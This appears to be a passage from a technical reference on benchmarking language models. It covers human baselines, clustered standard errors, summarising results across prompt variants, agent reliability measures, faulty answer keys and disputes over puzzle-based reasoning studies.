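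Even the best condition understated what people can do. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, people scored 60.6%, compared with almost 99% in the original report. The two tests used different answer formats and shared only some questions. But Kang and colleagues also showed the images at a fixed size, and they suspect that some details were too small to see. They recommend letting people zoom in when a question depends on detail. This also matters for Humanity's First Exam, because more than half of its prompts include an image.

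In a fair comparison, people and models get the same questions, answer options, scoring and instructions. When Kang and colleagues restored the original two to five options on a subset of questions, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points. If the model's prompt includes a hint that every question has a realistic answer, participants should see it too.

Readers also need to know who the people were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they could use. It also asks for any differences between the human test and the model's. These details matter for easy questions too, because colleagues who have written similar trick questions know what to look for, and their scores could make a test seem easier than the public would find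 it.

Effort is harder to control. People who earn a fixed fee per question make more money by answering quickly, so a low score may reflect a lack of effort. A small bonus for correct answers would help, as would questions that check whether participants are paying attention. Kang and colleagues included eight such checks and excluded anyone who failed more than two. A tester should choose the cut-off before looking at the results, because excluding people afterwards for wrong answers would make any test look easy. Recording how long people take would also help, because a question that requires three minutes and a page of notes isn't trivial, even if everyone gets it right.

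A wrong answer from a person may mean that the person made a mistake or that the question has another reasonable answer. Kelly and colleagues had a reviewer classify the 248 wrong human answers, and the reviewer blamed the person for 244. Yet the later audit removed almost half of the remaining families. The two results are compatible because the audit also covered the variants and the grading program, but they show that reviewing people's mistakes finds few of the faults in a test.

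Three of the 244 errors came from a single question about an event that never happened, which three of the four people answered with the name of a real treaty. They may all have fallen for the false premise, or they may have assumed that the writer had described a real event slightly wrongly. A reviewer can't tell which from the answer key. The tester could show participants the official answer and ask whether they accept it. Someone who miscounted will usually agree at once, while someone who read the question differently can explain why. CORE-100, the set of minimal pairs about hidden requirements, avoids relying on a key by keeping only scenarios on which at least four of five raters agreed.

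A human baseline for a family score also requires people to answer the variants. Each participant could answer all four prompts in a family, mixed in with other questions, and the tester could count how often all four were right. Each prompt should appear only once, because asking someone the same question six times would mostly measure memory. The matching figure for a model is its chance of answering all four prompts correctly with one attempt at each. The comparison would also show whether people fail the one variant that 15 of the 18 models failed.

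## Measuring and reporting variation across variants and runs

A good report lets the reader tell random slips from repeatable failures, which an average score can't do. It also includes an estimate of how much the score might have changed with different questions.

Consider a test with 50 families of easy questions, four variants per family and five runs per variant, or 1,000 answers in all. Model A has a 5% chance of getting any answer wrong. Model B always fails one variant in each of ten families and always answers the other variants correctly. Those ten variants produce 50 wrong answers, so both models score 95%.

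The chance that A gets all 20 answers in a family right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. B gets all 20 right in 80% of families. A majority vote over the five runs eliminates nearly all of A's errors, because the vote can be wrong only if at least three of the five answers are wrong, which happens about 0.1% of the time. Voting doesn't help B, because B is wrong on every run of the variants it fails.

### Three sources of variation

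Scores can vary between families, between the variants in a family, and between runs of the same variant. If the three kinds of variation are independent, the uncertainty in the average score on this test is

variance of the average = (family variance)/50 + (variant variance)/200 + (run variance)/1,000.

Variation between families shows which skills or topics are hard for the model. Variation between variants shows that the model is sensitive to features that shouldn't matter, and variation between runs shows how much its results depend on chance. Adding runs reduces only the uncertainty in the average score that comes from variation between runs. Adding variants per family also reduces the uncertainty from variation between variants, and adding families reduces the uncertainty from all three sources.

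All of A's variation is between runs, so raising the number of runs from five to twenty would halve the uncertainty in its score. The extra runs would not reduce the uncertainty in B's score, because B's answers never differ between runs.

Ten of B's families score 75% and the rest score 100%, but a single failed variant is enough to bring a family down to 75%. To find out whether some families are harder than others, the tester has to subtract the variation in family scores that individual variants would cause by themselves. For B, this leaves no variation between families.

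*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends separating variation in this way. It uses mixed models like those that Długosz and colleagues applied to GSM-Symbolic. NIST's summary, *New Report*, gives a real example that resembles A and B. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, one about simple tables of data and the other about whether arguments are valid. Their results on the table questions varied more from one question to the next, but less between attempts at the same question, than their results on the argument questions.

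Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variation between runs, unless the low temperature is itself the object of study. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. At a temperature of zero, the model always gets a question right if that chance is above 50%, and otherwise always gets it wrong. This removes the variation between runs but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. It can also change the average score. If the chances instead range from one third to 100%, the average rises from 67% to 75%.

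### Standard errors for questions that come in families

The usual formula for the standard error of a score is

SE = √( s(1 − s)/n ),

where s is the share of correct answers and n is the number of answers. For both models this gives √(0.95 × 0.05/1,000), or 0.7 percentage points. The formula treats the 1,000 answers as independent pieces of evidence. That is true of A's answers, but B's five wrong answers to one variant are the same piece of evidence five times over.

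Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that allows for related answers. The tester takes each answer's difference from the average, adds up the differences within each cluster (here, a family), squares the totals and combines them:

clustered SE = (1/n) × √( sum over families of (total difference in the family)² ).

For B, each right answer is 0.05 above the average and each wrong one is 0.95 below it. These differences sum to 20 × 0.05 = 1 in a family with 20 right answers, and to 15 × 0.05 − 5 × 0.95 = −4 in a family with a failed variant. The squares of the family sums add up to 40 × 1 + 10 × 16 = 200, so B's standard error is √200 / 1,000, or about 1.4 percentage points. A's standard error stays at about 0.7 points because its errors are unrelated and mostly cancel out within each family.

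A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. It runs from about 93.6% to 96.4% for A and 92.2% to 97.8% for B.

B's larger error comes from counting repeated runs as new evidence. Clustering by variant instead of by family gives nearly the same result, 1.5 points. The error by family is slightly lower because B never fails two variants in the same family. If its ten failures had been paired within five families, the error by family would be 2.1 points. Clustering by family accounts for both cases, so it is safer.

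Accounting for related questions can greatly increase the standard error on real benchmarks. MGSM consists of 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages, so each problem is a family of ten variants. Miller found that clustering by problem raised the standard error for an Anthropic model from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which means the 2,500 questions gave only about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On DROP, where many questions share a passage of text, clustering tripled the standard error.

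These formulas wrongly give a standard error of zero for a perfect score. A model that gets every answer right in all 50 families could still fail at least one question in up to about 6% of similar families, since a model with that failure rate would pass 50 families in a row about 5% of the time. This matters for tests of easy questions because strong models often score close to 100% on them.

The standard error also depends on which kind of accuracy the tester wants to estimate. Keller and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy, performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, performance on the wider set of similar questions. B's benchmark accuracy is exactly 95%, because another five runs would produce the same results. The standard error of 1.4 points applies to its generalized accuracy, since another 50 families might contain more or fewer of the variants it fails.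 According to NIST, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Generalizing in this way assumes that the questions are like a random sample from the wider set, which they rarely are. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 17.1% used any random sampling, and 27.0% included questions partly or wholly because they were easy to obtain. A standard error can't correct for a biased choice of questions, such as keeping only those that an earlier model failed.

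### Comparing two models on the same families

If two models answer different questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

SE(difference) = √( SE₁² + SE₂² ).

If they answer the same questions, they will usually find many of the same ones hard, which makes the comparison more precise. Miller's paired formula takes this into account:

SE(difference) = √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × r ),

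where r is the correlation between the two models' scores. The tester can also subtract one model's score from the other's in each family and calculate the standard error of those differences directly.

Suppose that B's developer releases an update that fixes six of the ten failed variants and breaks nothing, so the score rises from 95% to 98%. The unpaired formula gives a standard error of 1.7 points, so the 95% interval for the improvement runs from −0.3 to 6.3 points, which includes zero. The paired formula accounts for the correlation of 0.59 between the two versions' family scores, which lowers the standard error to 1.15 points. The interval then runs from 0.7 to 5.3 points, which is good evidence of a real improvement.

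When so few families change, a simple count is a useful check. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all six would change in the same direction only 1 time in 32. If the update had fixed only four variants, the improvement would still have been significant under the paired formula, but all four would change in the same direction 1 time in 8, which is weak evidence.

The same calculation works for one model under two conditions, such as original and reworded questions. The paired error shows whether the average changed, while the counts of matched pairs that Jiang and Zhai used show how many individual answers changed.

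Miller uses two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how standard errors can change the conclusion of a comparison. Galleon scores 2.5 points higher on a maths benchmark, with a paired standard error of 0.7 points. Dreadnought scores about 3 points higher on each of two other benchmarks, with paired standard errors of 2.1 and 1.7 points. Only Galleon's lead is statistically significant, even though Dreadnought leads on more benchmarks.

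When a leaderboard compares many models at once, some differences will look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026) presents a free software library that calculates clustered standard errors and corrects for the number of comparisons. In one public ranking, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after the correction.

### How many families and how many runs

A tester can work out in advance how large a test needs to be. Miller's formula for comparing two models on the same questions is

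n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ₁²/K₁ + σ₂²/K₂) / δ².

Here n is the number of independent questions and δ is the smallest difference the tester wants to detect. The term ω² measures how much the gap between the two models' true success rates varies from question to question. Each σ² is a model's average variance between runs, and each K is its number of runs. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

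With ω² = 1/9 and no variation between runs, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions. Miller therefore suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. Repeated runs can partly make up for a shortage of questions. In another example, with 198 questions and a lot of variation between runs, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7.5.

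For a test built from families, the family is the independent unit. To plan a comparison of models A and B, the tester replaces the bracketed term in the formula with the variance of the difference between their family scores. A contributes 0.0024 to this variance and B contributes 0.0100. With 50 families, the test can reliably detect only differences of 4.4 points or more. Detecting a one-point difference would take about 970 families at five runs per variant, and still 785 with unlimited runs.

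Adding new families is the best way to make an average more precise. For the same number of prompts, 100 families of four variants will give an average at least as precise as 50 families of eight. Extra variants within a family are useful for exposing flaws.

Repeated runs help more with diagnosis than with precision. Suppose model A has a 5% chance of failing each of 200 variants on any run, while model B always fails the same ten and passes the rest. With one run per variant, the two look alike because each fails about ten variants. With two runs, B fails the same ten variants twice, while A would be expected to fail only 0.5 variants twice. With three runs, A would fail some variant all three times in only about one test in 40. The tester can therefore run every variant a few times to find the suspicious ones, then use the remaining runs on those. The extra runs should not count toward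 the overall average, because the tester chose those variants for their failures.

### Mean, worst case, spread and quantiles

When a test uses many wordings, the tester has to decide how to summarise the results. Suppose each family in the example has an original question, a version with new names, a reordered version and a reworded one. If all ten of B's failures are on reordered questions, B scores 80% on those and 100% on the other three kinds. The mean is still 95%, but the worst case is 80% and the spread is 20 points.

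If B's failures are divided as evenly as possible among the four kinds of variant, B scores 94% on two kinds and 96% on the other two. That 2-point spread is smaller than the spread of about 3 points that A's random slips would typically produce. The spread between kinds of variant therefore reveals a general weakness, such as trouble with reordering, but can miss a flaw that takes a different form in each family.

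Taking the worst variant in each family and then averaging over families avoids this problem. B scores 80% on this measure no matter how its failures are arranged. A scores about 85%, even though its variants are equally hard, because the lowest of four noisy scores tends to be low by luck. With many more runs, A's score would rise towards 95% and B's would stay at 80%.

The choice of summary can also change which model ranks highest. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, had a language model write about 5,000 paraphrases of the instructions for 25 tasks, then tested up to 16 small open models on them. One model, T0pp, ranked first on a task with one wording and ninth with another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one model's accuracy by an average of 28 points and raised that of a larger model in the same family by 46. For 15 of the 25 tasks, at least two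 wordings produced rankings that mostly disagreed.

These results are history, and some of the variation may come from the scoring, since many of the tasks required an exact match with the answer key. The team's argument that different users need different summaries still applies. A developer who will put one fixed instruction into a product can look for the best wording, so the maximum score matters most. For a company presenting a new model, the team recommends the average. For a platform with many uses, it proposes a combined score:

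combined score = maximum × [1 − (maximum − average)].

On a rhyming task, the model Falcon-Instruct-7B scored 74% with its best wording but averaged 17% across wordings. Its combined score is the best score multiplied by one minus the gap between the best and average scores, which is 0.74 × (1 − 0.57), or 32%.

The highest score across wordings can be too high by luck. If 240 wordings each had a true score of 50%, and each was tested on its own random set of 100 questions, the best would score about 64%. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise developers to retest the winning wording on new questions. The lowest score can likewise be too low, and the spread between the two too wide. All three become more extreme as the tester adds wordings, so a spread over ten layouts, like the one that *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) cites from earlier work,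 isn't comparable with a spread over 100.

Maia Polo and colleagues prefer quantiles, which don't drift in this way. The 50% quantile, or median, describes typical performance. The 95% quantile is roughly what an expert prompt writer could achieve. The 5% quantile describes the low end for someone who knows nothing about prompts, which matters for a product aimed at the public.

Testing every question with every wording is expensive. MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, would need 1.4 million answers for 100 wordings. The team's method, PromptEval, tests a small sample of combinations, balanced so that every wording and every question comes up about equally often. It then estimates the rest with a model from educational testing. In its simplest form, this gives each wording a quality θ and each question a difficulty β, and the chance of a right answer is

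1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated score quantiles across 100 prompt wordings using only as many answers as it takes to test two wordings in full. Across three benchmarks, it needed as many answers as two to four full tests. It needed the fewest answers to estimate the median and more to estimate the extreme quantiles, which matter most for reliability.

PromptEval is less suited to finding basic reasoning flaws. In the simple model, a better wording helps on every question, and the hardest question is the hardest in every wording. B doesn't fit this pattern, because it fails a variant in one family and passes the corresponding variant in another. The method could estimate B's score for each kind of variant, but the estimates would hide individual failures among the combinations it didn't test, so a tester would have to run those combinations to find them.

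The table matches summaries to decisions.

| Decision | Most useful summary |
|---|---|
| Choosing a model for a product with one fixed instruction | Best wording, retested on new questions |
| Comparing models for general use | Mean over wordings |
| Releasing a product to people who will word requests in their own way | A low quantile, such as 5% |
| Finding out whether one kind of change causes trouble | Score for each kind of variant, and the spread |
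| Looking for a basic reasoning flaw | Worst variant in each family, and the share of families with every answer right |

With only four variants per family, a 5% quantile has no useful meaning, and the worst variant has to take its place.

### Reliability measures for agents

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) take a broader approach, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Their twelve measures cover consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, how well a model predicts its own failures, and how much harm those failures do. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents on GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks that require tools such as a web browser, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Each task had five runs and five paraphrases.

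The team defines a model's outcome consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the model completes the task, then averages over tasks. The measure is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. B scores 1.00 and A about 0.85. A's score would fall to 0.81 with unlimited runs, because a slightly unreliable model often gets the same result in all five runs by luck.

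As with pass^k, the model with the repeatable flaw does better on this measure. Rabanser and colleagues defend that result by arguing that a company can identify tasks that an agent always fails and keep it away from them, while random failures are harder to guard against. This is a sensible way to judge a product, but a tester looking for reasoning flaws still has to separately report the variants that the model always fails.

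One measure of robustness to paraphrases is the accuracy on paraphrased instructions divided by the accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Because it compares two averages, it misses changes that cancel out. GPT-5-mini would score 1 on the queue questions, since its average was slightly higher on the reworded versions.

Rabanser and colleagues also asked each model how confident it was after each task. A model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help identify the 5% of answers that are wrong. The team therefore measured separately whether each model was more confident when it succeeded than when it failed. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but on GAIA the ability to distinguish successes from failures has not, and it is worse in some of the newest models.

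The main finding is that reliability improved only slightly over the two years, while accuracy rose much more. Models often failed to repeat their successes, even though the team set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it. Small differences in how servers do arithmetic can still change an answer at that setting. Most models handled faulty tools and changed data formats well, but paraphrasing the instructions considerably lowered several models' accuracy on GAIA.

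Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team suggests that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more. Another possible reason is that small models fail the hard tasks every time, which counts as consistency under this measure.

The study provides little evidence about easy questions, because many of its tasks are hard and long. The airline results are also imprecise. With only 26 tasks, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 8 points if the model gets the same result on a given task in every run. The study ran each benchmark with a single harness, and another might have given different results.

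The same researchers sent their findings to NIST in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The draft sets out voluntary practices for testing language models and agents, and NIST opened it for comment until 31 March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

### The figures a report should contain

Bean and colleagues found that 16% of benchmarks in papers published between 2018 and 2024 used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. They counted any estimate or test, so at most 16% accounted for related questions. Doing so takes little extra work, because a tester who has run every variant several times already has the data needed. The table gives a minimum set of figures, with the values expected for A and B. Standard errors are in brackets, in percentage points.

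| Figure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Families, variants per family, runs per variant | 50, 4, 5 | 50, 4, 5 |
| Average accuracy, with error clustered by family | 95% (0.7) | 95% (1.4) |
| Families with all 20 answers right | 36% (7) | 80% (6) |
| Average accuracy on the worst variant in each family | 85% | 80% |
| Variants with both right and wrong answers | 23% | 0% |
| Variants wrong in every run | 0% | 5% |

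The models differ most in the last two rows. A looks much worse than B on the share of families with every answer right, but that share means little unless the reader knows how many answers each family required. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Humanity's First Exam resemble B's, which readers can see only because the exam's report gives figures for single prompts as well as for families.

If every family has the same few kinds of variant, the report should also give the score for each kind. If it claims that one model beats another, or that a change in wording lowers a score, it should give the paired difference with its clustered standard error. Every report should also state the exact model version, date, temperature, reasoning effort and harness.

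Finally, the tester should publish a file with one row per answer, listing the family, variant, run, response and mark. If the questions must stay secret, the tester should share the file privately with other researchers instead. Anyone with the file can recalculate the figures in the table. They can also read the responses to the variants that a model always fails and check whether the model or the question is at fault.

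## When the fault lies in the test

A question that a model fails on every run looks the same in the results whether the model reasons badly or the answer key is wrong. This matters most on easy tests. If a model scores 98% and 2% of the questions are faulty, the faults could account for every recorded failure.

### Wrong answer keys

Researchers tend to retire a benchmark once models score 90% to 95%, assuming that most of the remaining errors come from bad questions. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked this assumption on samples from fifteen older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and read every question where at least one model's answer differed from the answer key. If only the key was wrong, they corrected it. If the question contradicted itself, lacked information or had several reasonable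 answers, they removed it. They call the revised sets platinum benchmarks, on which a score of 100% should be possible.

One question in SVAMP, a set of simple maths problems, describes 28 cookies split equally among 14 bags and asks how many bags there are. The answer key gave 2, the number of cookies in each bag. A GSM8K question starts with ten stalls of cows and then divides 40 new cows among "the twenty stalls". SQuAD2.0, a reading test that deliberately includes unanswerable questions, contains "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" because a worker changed "is" to "isn't" in an ordinary question.

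Fourteen of the benchmarks contain only text. The team removed 310 of the 3,062 questions sampled from these and corrected the answer key for another 26, so 11% were faulty. They removed 352 of 600 questions from the fifteenth benchmark, which has questions about photographs. The table shows the average number of errors that 24 models made on four of the text benchmarks before and after the cleaning. Winograd tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to.

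| Benchmark | Questions sampled | Removed | Key corrected | Average errors before | Average errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 300 | 27 | 3 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 300 | 26 | 1 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| SQuAD2.0 | 250 | 86 | 4 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
| Winograd | 200 | 5 | 0 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

Bad questions caused about three quarters of the recorded errors on SVAMP but only a tenth of those on Winograd. A tester therefore can't apply a standard allowance for noise and has to read the questions.

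Models still made many errors on the cleaned benchmarks. OpenAI's o1, at high reasoning effort, made none on ten of the fifteen, but all 24 models got at least one cleaned GSM8K question wrong. These models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the counts don't describe newer models.

Some of the surviving errors followed a pattern. In one problem, 67 classrooms of 66 students need buses with six seats each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 by 6 to get exactly 737, then rounded up to 738 because there can't be a fraction of a bus. When the team generated similar problems whose answers were prime numbers, the model made this mistake 20% of the time. When asked which of two events happened second, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two other models chose the first event in more than 85% of generated questions. Gemini did so even after stating the order correctly. Generating new questions similar to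 one a model failed is a good check because an isolated mistake in the original answer key won't carry over to them.

The cleaning probably favoured the models slightly, because the team read only questions that some model had failed. If the answer key is wrong and every model gives the same wrong answer as the key, the question stays in and the models get credit for it. Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed such questions. Reading a random sample of the questions that every model passed would help estimate how many there are. Auditors can also introduce errors. Another team had re-marked 100 of the same questions, and the two teams disagreed about only one, where the other team's expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

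### River crossings that nobody can complete

A puzzle can be clearly worded and still have no solution, as happened in one of the most widely discussed AI papers of 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make larger step by step, using a program to check every move. They made 25 attempts per model at each size and found that accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, which differed between models. They concluded that reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini could not reason in a way that carries over to harder problems.

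In the river-crossing puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross a river by boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The test used a two-person boat for up to three pairs and a three-person boat for more pairs. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that a three-person boat can't get six or more pairs across. The checking program would have failed a model for saying that these puzzles can't be solved.

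A simple computer search would have caught this. With six pairs, each of the twelve people and the boat is on one of two banks, which gives 2^13, or 8,192, arrangements. A program can search all of them almost instantly to check whether any safe route exists.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. The model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four. A simple method solves this version. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until the last two pairs cross together. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout, and n pairs need 2n − 3 crossings, or 197 for 100 pairs. Gemini struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where there are far fewer safe routes. The number of pairs is therefore a poor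 measure of difficulty.

Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs. They reply that the models they tested mostly failed at three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings, so the impossible puzzles don't explain the result. This is a good defence of their findings about those models. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the two-person boat, so not all reasoning models of the time shared the failure.

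Lawsen also found a mismatch in another of the four puzzles, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks. The prompt required the shortest solution, but the marking program accepted any valid one. The shortest solution can be far harder to find, so a model that followed the instructions might have spent extra effort that earned no credit. Comparing the prompt with the marking rule line by line would have exposed the difference.

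### Whether the models ran out of room

The longest argument was about the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The solver moves one disk at a time to rebuild the stack on another peg, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves.

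Lawsen objected that long solutions might not fit into a model's answer. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most of the models in the study could produce at most 64,000. At about 10 tokens per move, the solution for eight disks takes 2,550 tokens, twelve disks take about 41,000, and thirteen take about 82,000, which is over that limit. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all puzzles with more than twelve disks. But the models had already begun to fail at seven or eight disks, where the solution fits well within the limit.

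In a revised comment, Lawsen concedes this and argues that the models chose to stop early. One had written that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". Marking such an answer as a reasoning failure is a mistake, which testers can avoid by recording where and how each answer goes wrong, as Shojaee and colleagues did. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255, and with ten disks it came within the first 100 or so of 1,023. Saving space doesn't explain these illegal moves.

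*BeyondBench* (2025) describes such a failure. A small Qwen model got the first 22 moves of a seven-disk puzzle right, then put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It kept making invalid moves and wrote at move 63 that every disk was in place, although the shortest solution takes 127 moves.

Two replications also suggest that the output limit was not the main cause. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens for puzzles of up to eight disks, and no answer reached the limit. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. Its success rate still dropped at about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together began to struggle at just four disks, often moving disks back and forth endlessly.

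Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and nearly all the programs worked, though there were few trials. This task requires a different skill, because the program is a standard exercise that a model can write from memory without being able to carry out its steps. According to The Decoder, Lawsen later described the comment, written largely by Claude Opus, as a joke full of errors. The comment's point about impossible river crossings is still correct.

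### Small errors that add up

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) interpret a sudden drop in accuracy as the point at which a model stops understanding the problem. They tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles and found that accuracy often fell by more than half once a puzzle passed a certain size. They argue that a model following a real method should get worse gradually, and that an abrupt drop suggests pattern matching.

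But their own formula gives the chance of success as p^L, where L is the number of moves and p is the probability that each move is right, and this produces an abrupt drop even when the model's method stays the same. In the table below, the third column assumes that every move has a 0.5% chance of error, and the last column assumes that errors build up as the answer gets longer.

| Disks | Moves | Success with constant errors, % | Success with errors that build up, % |
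|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86 | 100 |
| 6 | 63 | 73 | 92 |
| 7 | 127 | 53 | 46 |
| 8 | 255 | 28 | 14 |
| 9 | 511 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1 | 1 |

The last column uses a formula from Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They suggest that a model's attention mechanism, which picks out the earlier text that matters for the next token, is always slightly off. These small errors accumulate until a wrong token wins. For a task of length c, they derive

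accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where r is the noise rate, q is roughly the number of directions in which an error could lead to a plausible wrong token, Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version. When q is 2, this simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

The table uses illustrative values of q = 2 and r = 0.0001. Accuracy stays near 100% on short tasks, then falls steeply as tasks get longer.

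Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. For the Tower of Hanoi, they told the models exactly how to choose each move and labelled the disks at random so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy still fell as the number of moves grew, following the formula's curve. They conclude that the models failed because noise accumulated, not because their reasoning collapsed.

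This doesn't prove their account of the cause, since a curve with two adjustable values can fit many patterns. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, although it fitted once the researchers prescribed a method. It also doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve disks but after move 100 with ten. If errors depended only on how far the model had got, adding disks would not make the first one come earlier.

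The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Shojaee and colleagues also gave models the algorithm and found that it didn't help, as you'd expect if the models already knew the method and slipped while carrying it out. A model that can't reliably follow a simple rule it has just read still has a basic reasoning flaw by this reference's definition. But the flaw is in carrying out many steps, and the result is weak evidence about whether the model can work out what to do. To separate the two, *LEAD* (2026) supplies the strategy and has the model write both its next move and the resulting position, so a tester can tell whether it chose the wrong move or lost track of the disks.

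None of these puzzle studies compared the models with people under the same conditions. Many people who understand the Tower of Hanoi would still make a mistake in 1,023 moves.

### One model, two harnesses

Shojaee and colleagues gave the models no tools, because running a program would produce the moves without testing whether a model could follow the steps. The researcher Lawrence Chan, quoted by The Decoder, asked why anyone should judge a language model without tools when even chat apps give it a code interpreter. Both positions are reasonable, but they call for different tests, and readers need to know which test produced a score to interpret it.

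GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, show how much scores can differ between harnesses. Every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out, according to a news report by Buntz (2026) in Research & Development World. ARC Prize, which organises the benchmark, published Astra's scores with two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

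| Reasoning effort | Standard harness, % | OpenAI's harness, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The 62.7% measures how well Astra plays, and decides what to write down, through the same minimal interface as every other model, while the 99.9% measures how well it plays with the memory features its maker built for it.

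The second column shows that Astra could work out nearly all the games, so most of its failures with the standard harness probably came from losing information between requests. Poor note-taking is a real weakness, but a different one from being unable to infer the rules. ARC Prize now plans to report both scores with clear labels.

OpenAI says in a footnote to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that its harness changes two settings to better match real use and doesn't specifically target this benchmark. The announcement also says the reported scores are the highest at any effort setting. Choosing the best of six results can inflate a score, though the other five are close here.

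The announcement's comparison of models is more misleading. It puts Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. The article's title overstates the harness's role, because the harness can't explain a gap between two models that both used it.

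### Giving people and models the same chance

ARC Prize compared Astra with about 500 members of the public. With OpenAI's harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline for each level is the median among people who completed it, so it leaves out anyone who gave up. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a setup that let it write and run code, but warns against comparing that result directly with the results of people, who had no such tools or even a scratch pad.

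In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, Firestone (2020) distinguishes competence, which is what someone or something is capable of, from performance, which is what it does in a particular situation. A fluent speaker who stumbles over a sentence when tired still knows the grammar. Firestone argues that researchers make this allowance for people but often treat a machine's error as proof that it lacks the ability.

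One of Firestone's examples is a set of images that look like random patterns to people but that a vision system confidently labels as objects. People who can say anything describe a pattern. When researchers asked people to guess which of several labels the machine had chosen, they usually guessed correctly. Part of the apparent difference between people and machines therefore came from the answers each could give. Firestone suggests putting human-like limits on machines, putting machine-like limits on people, or adapting the task so that each has a fair chance to show the same ability.

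Lampinen (2024) applied this reasoning to language models in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* An earlier study had found that models did worse than people at choosing verbs in sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty". But the people had first received instructions and training examples, while the models had seen only the sentences. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, a large model did better than the people had, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen. The human data also suggested that people might at first have been guessing on the hardest sentences.

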